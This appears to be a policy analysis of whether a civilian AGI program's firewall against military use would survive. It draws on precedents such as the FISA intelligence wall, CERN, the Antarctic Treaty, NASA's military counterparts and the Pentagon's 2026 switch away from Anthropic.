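Automatic expiry has a mixed record. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, but Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations of the Act since 1950. When the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used other statutes to give military orders priority. After it lapsed again in October 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably place new orders under old ones, according to Haynes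 Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. An expiry clause for an AGI program should therefore stop existing work as well as new requests.

Notice to Congress helps most when the president has to give it personally. A 2026 bill, H.R. 7688, would set a one-year limit on using the Defense Production Act to control the civilian distribution of a material. The president could add up to 180 days only by reporting to Congress that national defense required it, and could not delegate that report (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The same rule for AI would prevent a defense official from quietly extending military use. But notice alone would not stop a determined president, as Eisenhower's 1959 transfer shows.

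A required vote is the strongest of these remedies. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto. If an emergency order instead expired after 30 days unless Congress extended it, the president would need majorities in both houses. Members might still approve almost anything during an attack, so the charter should also limit what the president can order before they vote. For example:

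> In a declared emergency, the president may order the agency in writing to perform a named defensive task for the armed forces on the agency's own machines. The president shall report the order to Congress within two days. All work under the order shall stop after 30 days unless Congress extends the order by law. No emergency law permits the agency to give the armed forces a copy of a model unless that law names this section.

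This clause would let the agency defend military networks immediately. It would also forbid the seventh and eighth orders in the crisis above, but it would not limit the third, fourth and fifth. To limit those, the charter would have to reserve a minimum amount of computing power for civilian work, require an unclassified count of military tasks, and allow only people who already worked at the agency to serve as acting head.

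## What security crises have done to other legal walls

Presidents took sixteen years to move the atomic stockpile from civilian to military custody, but a legal barrier can fall much faster. Congress removed the main legal support for "the wall" between American intelligence officers and criminal investigators 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That wall did not separate civilians from the military, but it is the best documented case of a legal barrier collapsing in a security crisis, because the 9/11 Commission later read the memos behind it and questioned the people who wrote them. The Antarctic Treaty's ban on military measures and the ban on military work at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have both lasted more than 60 years.

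### How the wall grew

The FBI investigates both ordinary crimes and foreign spies and terrorists. To tap a phone in a criminal case, it must show a judge probable cause of a crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which followed revelations that the FBI had spied on dissidents and politicians, set separate rules for intelligence surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve this surveillance in secret if the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. A senior official also had to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence. The worry was that prosecutors would use intelligence surveillance to avoid the rules for criminal cases.

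The 1978 Act did not forbid the government to use what it learned to prosecute people. A stricter rule came from a 1980 appeals court decision about a man accused of spying for Vietnam. The FBI had tapped his phone without a warrant before the Act existed, and the judges held that the tap was lawful only while the government was acting "primarily" for intelligence reasons. Other courts applied this "primary purpose" test to the Act, and the Justice Department adopted it during the 1980s.

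In 1994, the Justice Department's intelligence policy office, which took the FBI's requests to the surveillance court, feared that a judge would throw out the evidence against Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. Prosecutors had worked closely with FBI agents on the case. The office's acting head, Richard Scruggs, proposed a "Chinese wall" between intelligence and criminal staff, according to *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe 2004), a study for the 9/11 Commission's staff. The FBI and the department's Criminal Division objected to letting his office control what information they shared with each other.

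After a year of argument, Attorney General Janet Reno issued looser procedures on July 19, 1995. They covered only information from the FBI's own intelligence investigations, so the CIA and the NSA could still share theirs, and they did not restrict sharing between FBI agents. They also required the FBI to notify prosecutors of evidence of a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could advise agents on how to keep a prosecution possible, but could not direct or control the investigation.

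### Stricter in practice than on paper

The intelligence policy office made itself the gatekeeper of what prosecutors learned. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004) reports that the office threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant requests unless it had this control. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could be a "career stopper". Agents could lose a warrant or a job for sharing too much but usually faced no penalty for sharing too little.

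Senior officials knew about the problem for years. In 1996 they drafted a memo explaining that staff had misread the procedures, but apparently never sent it. A working group in 1997 decided there was no point in Reno issuing a memo that amounted to "And I really mean it this time." Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 all found that staff were not sharing as the procedures required. In late 2000 Reno twice turned down reforms because the intelligence policy office would not agree to them.

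Meanwhile, the surveillance court and the NSA added other barriers. In December 1999 the court began requiring its permission before anyone shared information from certain wiretaps related to Osama bin Laden with prosecutors or with FBI agents working on related criminal cases. It tightened the rule in 2000 after learning that many of the FBI's applications contained errors. The NSA labeled all its bin Laden reports with a warning that barred sharing them with criminal investigators without permission. Only some of the reports needed the warning, but the agency thought sorting them would be too much work.

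### The summer of 2001

On June 11, 2001, an FBI analyst showed agents in New York a photograph of Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would help hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The agents were investigating the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*. The analyst had NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but she withheld them because of the warning on them. A CIA analyst in the room knew that Mihdhar had a US visa and did not mention it.

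In late August the FBI analyst learned that Mihdhar was in the country and asked the New York office to find him. One of the *Cole* agents wanted to join the search, but the analyst told him the wall prohibited it. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The office assigned the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and allowed 30 days to start work.

No rule kept the *Cole* agent out, and the NSA had already approved sharing its reports with him. The 9/11 Commission concluded that "everyone involved was confused about the rules". It thought that, with some luck, a better search might have found Mihdhar and his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot.

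Officials disagreed about how much blame the wall deserved. Attorney General John Ashcroft (2004), in *Testimony of Attorney General John Ashcroft*, called it the "single greatest structural cause" of the attacks. He blamed the July 1995 procedures and a March 1995 memo by Jamie Gorelick, then the deputy attorney general. Grewe replies that Gorelick's memo applied to only two cases and that the July procedures did not govern the information at issue in the search for Mihdhar. Ashcroft's deputy had reaffirmed those procedures on August 6, 2001. Grewe worked for the Commission, of which Gorelick was a member by 2004, but the text of the procedures supports Grewe's account. Ashcroft has a better case against the habits that grew up around the procedures, because those habits kept an experienced agent out of the search. *The FISA Wall and Federal Investigation*, a law journal article, calls the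 wall a "disastrous policy", but nobody can know whether the attacks would have failed without it.

### How fast it fell

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Congress passes the surveillance act | – |
| 1980 | An appeals court introduces the "primarily" test | 2 years |
| July 1995 | Reno issues her procedures | 15 years |
| December 1999 | The surveillance court adds its own barrier | 4 years |
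| September 11, 2001 | The attacks | 21 months |
| October 26, 2001 | The Patriot Act changes "the purpose" to "a significant purpose" | 45 days |
| March 6, 2002 | Ashcroft ends the limits on prosecutors' advice | 4 months |
| May 17, 2002 | The surveillance court restores some of them | 10 weeks |
| November 18, 2002 | An appeals court overrules it | 6 months |
| March 2006 | Congress makes "a significant purpose" permanent | 3 years |

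Under the new wording, the government could seek a warrant even if it mainly wanted to prosecute the target. But the surveillance court's opinion in *In re All Matters Submitted to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Lamberth, 2002) still barred prosecutors from recommending or directing surveillance. The government then brought the first appeal in the court's history.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *In re: Sealed Case* (2002) upheld the Patriot Act and found that the 1978 Act had never required the wall, which the Justice Department had observed for some two decades. The Act defines foreign intelligence to include information needed to protect against spying, sabotage and terrorism, and prosecution is one way of stopping them. The judges noted that the government had apparently never made this argument before, in court or to Congress. They also reported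 testimony that the wall "may well have contributed" to missed chances to anticipate the attacks.

The same ruling preserved a small part of the wall. The judges reasoned that by writing "a significant purpose", Congress had required courts to treat intelligence and prosecution as different purposes. The government therefore still may not use an intelligence warrant solely to punish past crimes.

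The new wording was originally set to expire on December 31, 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*. That year the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed making it permanent, and Congress did so a few months later. But lawmakers do not always side with the security agencies once a crisis has passed. Section 702, which was added later to the 1978 law and covers surveillance of foreigners' messages, lapsed in 2026. Guariglia (2026), in *The 702 Ultimatum*, had demanded a warrant requirement as a condition of renewing it. More than a month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that Congress was in no hurry to restore it.

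The drafters of an AGI charter could learn from the 1995 procedures that staff tend to read a ban broadly when they can be punished for forbidden sharing but not for failing to share. If a civilian program withheld a warning of an attack when its charter allowed the warning, Congress might abolish the whole firewall. The charter should list what staff must pass on, provide a way to get quick answers in doubtful cases, and penalize withholding a required warning.

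### CERN

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* states that the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. The same military clause appears in the Dutch treaty series from 1953 (Tractatenblad, 1953) and in the Slovenian gazette that published the convention when Slovenia joined (Uradni list, 2025). A 1971 revision of the convention (CERN, 2017) left the clause in place.

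The duty to publish makes the ban harder to reinterpret, since a secret defense project would violate that duty even if members called the project peaceful. But it also gives every army access to CERN's results. In the 1980s the physicist André Gsponer and other critics objected to military interest in CERN's antimatter research, in which scientists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory took part. CERN could make far too little antimatter for a weapon.

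Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strained CERN's openness more than its ban on military work. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024. The large experiments delayed journal publication for about a year because their members could not agree whether to name Russian institutes. CERN kept its agreement with an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow, although Ukrainian scientists accused that institute of ties to Russia's arms industry. Many of CERN's member governments accepted a defense mandate for ESA in 2025 but did not change CERN's ban on military work.

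### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1961 and covers the area below 60 degrees south latitude. Its original twelve members included the United States and the Soviet Union. Any member with voting rights can send inspectors to any station at any time, without asking permission.

The Antarctic Treaty's ban on military activity faced its most direct test in 1982, when Argentina and Britain, both original members with overlapping claims in Antarctica, fought over the Falkland Islands. Neither side fought inside the treaty area, though the war ended with the surrender of an Argentine outpost about 40 miles north of it, in the South Sandwich Islands.

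Military use of Antarctica is harder to recognize today. The Argentine and Chilean armed forces run several research stations, as the treaty allows. A satellite dish at a station can receive weather data, but it can also support military navigation or intercept signals, and an inspector who sees the dish may not be able to tell what its data is for. Some American analysts raised concerns about such military uses at Qinling, a station that China opened in 2024.

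Relations between the members have worsened since 2022. Many delegates walked out of that year's treaty meeting in Berlin when Russia's representative spoke, and Russia and China have repeatedly blocked new marine reserves in a related commission. The members decide by consensus, so one government can stop the others from weakening the military ban or from updating it to deal with equipment such as satellite dishes.

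### Four explanations of survival

| Limit | Low military or security value? | Many parties must consent? | Outside inspection? | Alternatives for security agencies? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's clause | Yes | Yes | No, but open results | Yes | In force since 1954 |
| Antarctic ban | Fairly low | Yes, including rivals | Yes | Yes | In force since 1961 |
| Intelligence wall | No | No | No, but a court supervised it | Few | Mostly gone by 2002 |
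| Atomic custody | No | No | No | No | Gone by 1967 |
| Japan's space resolution | Not after 1998 | No | No | American satellites | Replaced in 2008 |
| ESA's clause | Not after 2022 | Yes, mostly allies | No | Some | Same words, new meaning |

Low military value fits the outcomes best, but the founders of these institutions partly chose that low value. Nuclear research looked militarily useful in 1953, but CERN's founders directed the laboratory toward high-energy physics and away from reactors and weapons. The founders of an AGI program cannot make the same choice, because their aim is a system that can do almost any mental work, including military planning.

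Requiring many parties' consent did not preserve the original meaning of ESA's clause. ESA's members were mostly allies who feared the same enemy, so they had little reason to object when the meaning changed. In Antarctica, each member has rivals who would object to a military base. A consent requirement therefore probably protects a limit better when some of the parties distrust each other. The founders in Forethought's proposed AGI project are all American allies, so the project would have the same weakness as ESA. Adding China would help, but it would make the project much harder to agree on and its secrets harder to protect.

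CERN has stayed civilian without outside inspection, so inspection cannot be essential. Publication and thousands of visiting researchers provide some of the same scrutiny there. An AGI program could admit inspectors, although they might miss a copied model. It could not safely be as open as CERN, because publishing a powerful model's weights would make them available to every army.

The last explanation is that armies tolerate a limit as long as they can get what they need elsewhere. Governments have weapons laboratories outside CERN and bases outside Antarctica. Japan kept its space program civilian while American satellites met its needs, and stretched the rule when it no longer trusted them to do so.

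These six cases cannot show which explanation is right, because CERN and Antarctica both have low military value, many parties and good alternatives, and any of these could explain their survival. The list also consists of famous cases, so it could easily miss a minor rule that held for decades or one that officials broke in secret. Scholars disagree about what counts as survival. ESA's clause has kept its wording but not its original meaning, and even the intelligence wall left a remnant in the law.

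Alternatives are still the most practical of the four for an American AGI program. In 2026 the Defense Department could buy advanced models from several companies that had agreed to allow all lawful uses, so it had less need for a civilian agency's model. If the state program absorbed those companies, as Belfield's proposed partnership eventually would, the department would lose that alternative and have a much stronger reason to break the firewall.

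## The argument that a civilian firewall only moves military work elsewhere

Critics argue that firewalls are pointless if the barred work simply moves to a separate military program. The agency would stay civilian, but military use of AI would not fall. A firewall could even do harm if the new program is more secret and adds to an arms race.

### The premises

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would make it false |
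|---|---|---|
| 1. The armed forces want what the civilian program can do | Empirical | They have little use for it |
| 2. The firewall denies it to them | Partly legal, partly empirical | The civilian agency may serve them, or the military work was never the agency's |
| 3. Nothing stops them from getting it through a second program | Empirical | A legal ban, or too little money, staff, chips or power |
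| 4. The second program is more secret and less restrained | Empirical | Strong oversight of military work |
| 5. The second program adds to the total effort | Empirical | Both programs need the same scarce chips and people |

The first three premises support the conclusion that military work moves elsewhere, but only the last two give reason to think the move makes things worse. A defender of firewalls could therefore accept that the work moves and still think a firewall worthwhile.

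Supporters of this argument also assume, though they rarely say so, that without a firewall the military would have been content to use the civilian program. If the military would have built its own program anyway, the firewall did not move the work elsewhere.

### The space programs beside NASA

Large military and intelligence programs have run beside NASA for its whole history, but the order of events doesn't fit the argument that a civilian firewall moved the work there. The Air Force hired Lockheed to develop a reconnaissance satellite in 1956. Eisenhower approved Corona, a spy satellite run by the CIA and the Air Force, in February 1958, five months before he signed the Space Act that created NASA.

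*Space Roles and Missions* (2025), by Garretson and Schnabel of the American Foreign Policy Council, describes the early American space effort as a set of competing military projects that continued after NASA opened. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to centralize satellite intelligence, and the government did not admit its existence until 1992. The NRO was more secret than NASA, as the fourth premise predicts, but it took over work that had begun before NASA existed. The Space Act's defense exception had also left that work with the Defense Department, so the second premise fails. The spy satellites would almost certainly have existed without NASA.

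Human spaceflight is a better case for the critics, because Eisenhower gave NASA a mission that the Air Force wanted. The Air Force kept working on Dyna-Soar, a winged spacecraft it had started in 1957. McNamara canceled Dyna-Soar in December 1963 and on the same day announced the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a small station for two military astronauts. Its public purpose was to run experiments, but it was secretly meant to photograph the Soviet Union with a large camera that the NRO was developing.

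The laboratory's crews would have flown in a modified version of NASA's Gemini capsule, which made the military program cheaper to start. It was still too expensive to finish, and the Nixon administration canceled it in June 1969, after the government had spent about $1.6 billion but before any crew had flown. The government also needed money for the Vietnam War, and uncrewed satellites could do most of the laboratory's work. Some military work did move elsewhere in this case, but that effort ended in cancellation. The Air Force might have built something similar anyway, since it had asked for a human spaceflight program before NASA existed.

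The president's annual aeronautics and space reports show how the two sides grew. These totals, in billions of 2022 dollars, are sums of the yearly budget figures in NASA's edition for fiscal 2021 and 2022.

| Fiscal years | NASA, space only | Defense Department, space | Defense share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1969 | 243.8 | 102.2 | 30% |
| 1970–1979 | 152.9 | 90.1 | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 166.9 | 261.3 | 61% |
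| 1990–1999 | 225.5 | 236.5 | 51% |
| 2000–2009 | 216.0 | 283.8 | 57% |
| 2010–2012 | 68.5 | 103.1 | 60% |
| 2013–2019 | 152.9 | 78.9 | 34% |
| 2020–2022 | 71.3 | 44.8 | 39% |

The drop after 2012 reflects a change in the Defense Department's method of estimating in fiscal 2013, not a real cut. The department's reported figure fell from $33.6 billion to $13.4 billion in a year. The NRO has no line of its own, so nobody can tell from these tables how much intelligence spending they include.

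The Defense Department's space budget tripled between 1959 and 1964. It then stayed nearly level for the rest of the decade, while NASA's peaked and fell. Between 1979 and 1988 it almost quadrupled. NASA's division of work with the military changed little over those thirty years, so it can't explain the swings. Competition with the Soviet Union and the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense program begun in 1984, explain them better. The figures can't show what the military would have spent without NASA, but they give little support to the idea that NASA's civilian status drove military spending up.

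### How fast the Pentagon replaced a supplier

The Anthropic dispute of 2026 tested displacement on a small scale, with a company's contract terms in place of a firewall. The third premise held up well. When the dispute began, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run in the Pentagon's classified environment, according to Scientific American. The department therefore had no ready substitute there when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude on February 27.

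In mid-March the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told Breaking Defense (2026) that he expected minimal disruption because people use every model in much the same way. About two months after Trump's order, the department announced agreements with seven AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. By September 10, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of classified work had moved and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

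Michael had good reason to make the change sound easy. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) doubted in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the department had found an adequate replacement. But the press reports they cite on the military's trouble removing Claude are from March, so those reports don't contradict Michael's September figure. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could equal four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the military's platform, which didn't allow users to build agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence that the substitute models were worse.

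After an earlier refusal, the work also moved to another company. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to find targets in military imagery. Palantir quickly took over the contract. Toh and Mullins note that Palantir now owns the resulting targeting platform, although taxpayers funded its development.

The department is also making such exits easier. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that U.S. Cyber Command is building systems that can switch between models from any vendor or country, including open-source Chinese ones. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" that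 conflicts with administration policy. Under that rule, military work will tend to move toward the suppliers with the fewest objections, which supports the fourth premise.

The fifth premise is harder to judge. The department now pays several suppliers where it had depended on one, but Michael called that dependence a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute", so the department might have bought the other models anyway.

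### Whether the department could train its own model

Buying a model is much easier than building one, and the Defense Department mostly buys its models. GenAI.mil, its main AI platform for unclassified work, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 31, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Even the "alternatives" to Claude that officials promised in March were other companies' models, which the department would install.

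The Department of War wants its own computing power. Its 2027 budget request includes $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal* reports a plan for $29.5 billion in 2027 alone. The money would replace scattered clusters of chips with new data centers at multiple sites, built to handle top secret work, according to budget documents that DefenseScoop quotes.

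That is not a lot of money by the standards of frontier AI. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 to $60 billion. At that price the whole arsenal would have less than one gigawatt of capacity, divided among several sites. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 will use 5 gigawatts, and Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The arsenal would be more useful for running and adapting models than for training the most advanced ones.

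The department may not get the money either. The $46 billion is mandatory spending, which makes up $350 billion of the department's $1.45 trillion request, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Republicans had hoped to pass that part without Democratic votes. By late October that seemed unlikely, and defense officials were working on a total closer to $1.1 trillion, according to Rainey (2026), in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory requests into the regular budget. Even if the bill passes, about $281 billion of the requests will still need another source of funding.

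Money for military AI software is also short. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) criticizes an $87.6 billion emergency request in June for including no dedicated money for it. He says commands mostly buy this software from their operating budgets, which the Iran war had drained. He acknowledges that his company sells such software.

The department would find it harder to hire staff than to get chips. A defense priority rating can put its chip orders ahead of other customers' orders, but it can't compel researchers to take government jobs at a fraction of their current pay. Toh and Mullins trace the department's dependence on companies to decades of outsourcing, during which it gave up its own capacity to build and maintain technology.

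The department therefore probably could not train a frontier model by itself in the next few years, but it could pay a company to do it, as it does with aircraft and missiles. A second AGI program would most likely be a defense contract with an existing laboratory, and the third premise will be true as long as such laboratories exist and are willing to take the work.

### Delay, reassurance and separate rules

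Defenders of firewalls reply that a second program takes time and money. Their best example is the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, which was cancelled because of its expense. The Anthropic case supports them less, because the department needed only about seven months to switch to competing products that were already on sale. A firewall would cause a longer delay if the civilian program were well ahead of every company. But it would also delay defensive uses, and a government that feared a rival might pay almost anything to shorten the delay.

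American views of China cast doubt on another reply, that a visible civilian program may reassure rivals even if a military one exists beside it. Garretson and Schnabel point out that China's civilian space agency is not wholly separate from its military, and they treat every major Chinese space achievement as potentially useful to both. Chinese analysts could reason the same way about an American AGI agency with a classified program beside it. Reassuring rivals would also require inspections of the military program, which a firewall around the civilian one doesn't provide.

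The most persuasive reply is that lawmakers can regulate separate military work as military work. A model built to select targets can go through weapons testing and legal review, and the armed services committees can ask about its budget. If the same work were hidden inside a general-purpose civilian program, the rules for weapons might never apply to it.

This works only if someone outside the military program can see what that program does. The NRO was an official secret for three decades, and few members of Congress knew what it did. The Defense Department also writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, and Crowell & Moring expects it to revise that policy soon, possibly radically. Toh and Mullins add that a military that rents its models has limited ability to oversee them. They want the government to rebuild its own capacity, especially over the data that military AI depends on. In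 their view, a military program inside the government could be easier to control than the same work at a contractor.

### Closing the exit

A government could also make the third premise false by banning large training runs outside the civilian program. Members of Forethought's international project would agree to such a ban, and the American government's promise would presumably bind its armed forces. Forethought expects a monopoly to let the project slow down, forbid especially dangerous uses, and better secure the model weights. It also expects that a larger lead over competitors could reduce the pressure to develop dangerous military applications.

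The ban would deny the armed forces the next generation of models, and the gap between their models and civilian ones would grow with every new civilian model. They could still use the models they already have and adapt them with modest computing power.

But a monopoly makes control of the civilian program more valuable. A defense department with seven suppliers can turn to another if one refuses. If the civilian program is the only legal source, the department would have to get a refusal overridden through the president, an emergency order or a new law. Forethought itself lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of centralizing AGI development rather than leaving it to regulated companies.

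The atomic bomb is the closest precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the civilian commission ownership of the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it, so the armed forces had no lawful way to start a rival program. They pressed for the commission's weapons instead, and by 1967 they held all of them. The monopoly kept the design and production of weapons under civilian control. A similar result would be less useful for AI, because model weights are easy to copy and retrain.

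A monopoly therefore trades the risk that military work moves elsewhere for a higher risk that the military captures the program. That could be a bad trade, because displacement at least leaves a civilian program for the public to use, while capture of the only program leaves none outside military control.

### When displacement is complete, partial or absent

| Displacement | Conditions | Cases |
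|---|---|---|
| Complete | A capable organization already exists, may lawfully do the work and wants the money | Missile guidance after MIT gave up the Draper Laboratory; the uses that Anthropic refused to allow |
| Partial | A second program is possible but expensive, slow or less capable | The Manned Orbiting Laboratory |
| Absent, because the need is met | The military gets what it wants from the civilian program or an ally | Atomic weapons; Japan's use of American satellites before 1998 |
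| Absent, because the exit is closed | The law bans a second program, or nobody can afford one, and the firewall holds | No clear case |

The table omits the spy satellites because they were never displaced. The empty last row matters most for an AGI program. It describes the outcome that supporters of a monopoly hope for, in which the military badly wants a capability, has no other source and still doesn't get it.

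In 2026 the United States armed forces could buy from AI companies anything those companies already sold, even if a state program refused to provide it. A state program that only matched the companies could therefore refuse every military request without much effect on what the armed forces could do. If the program pulled years ahead, its refusals would begin to limit the armed forces, giving them a reason they lack today to oppose the firewall.
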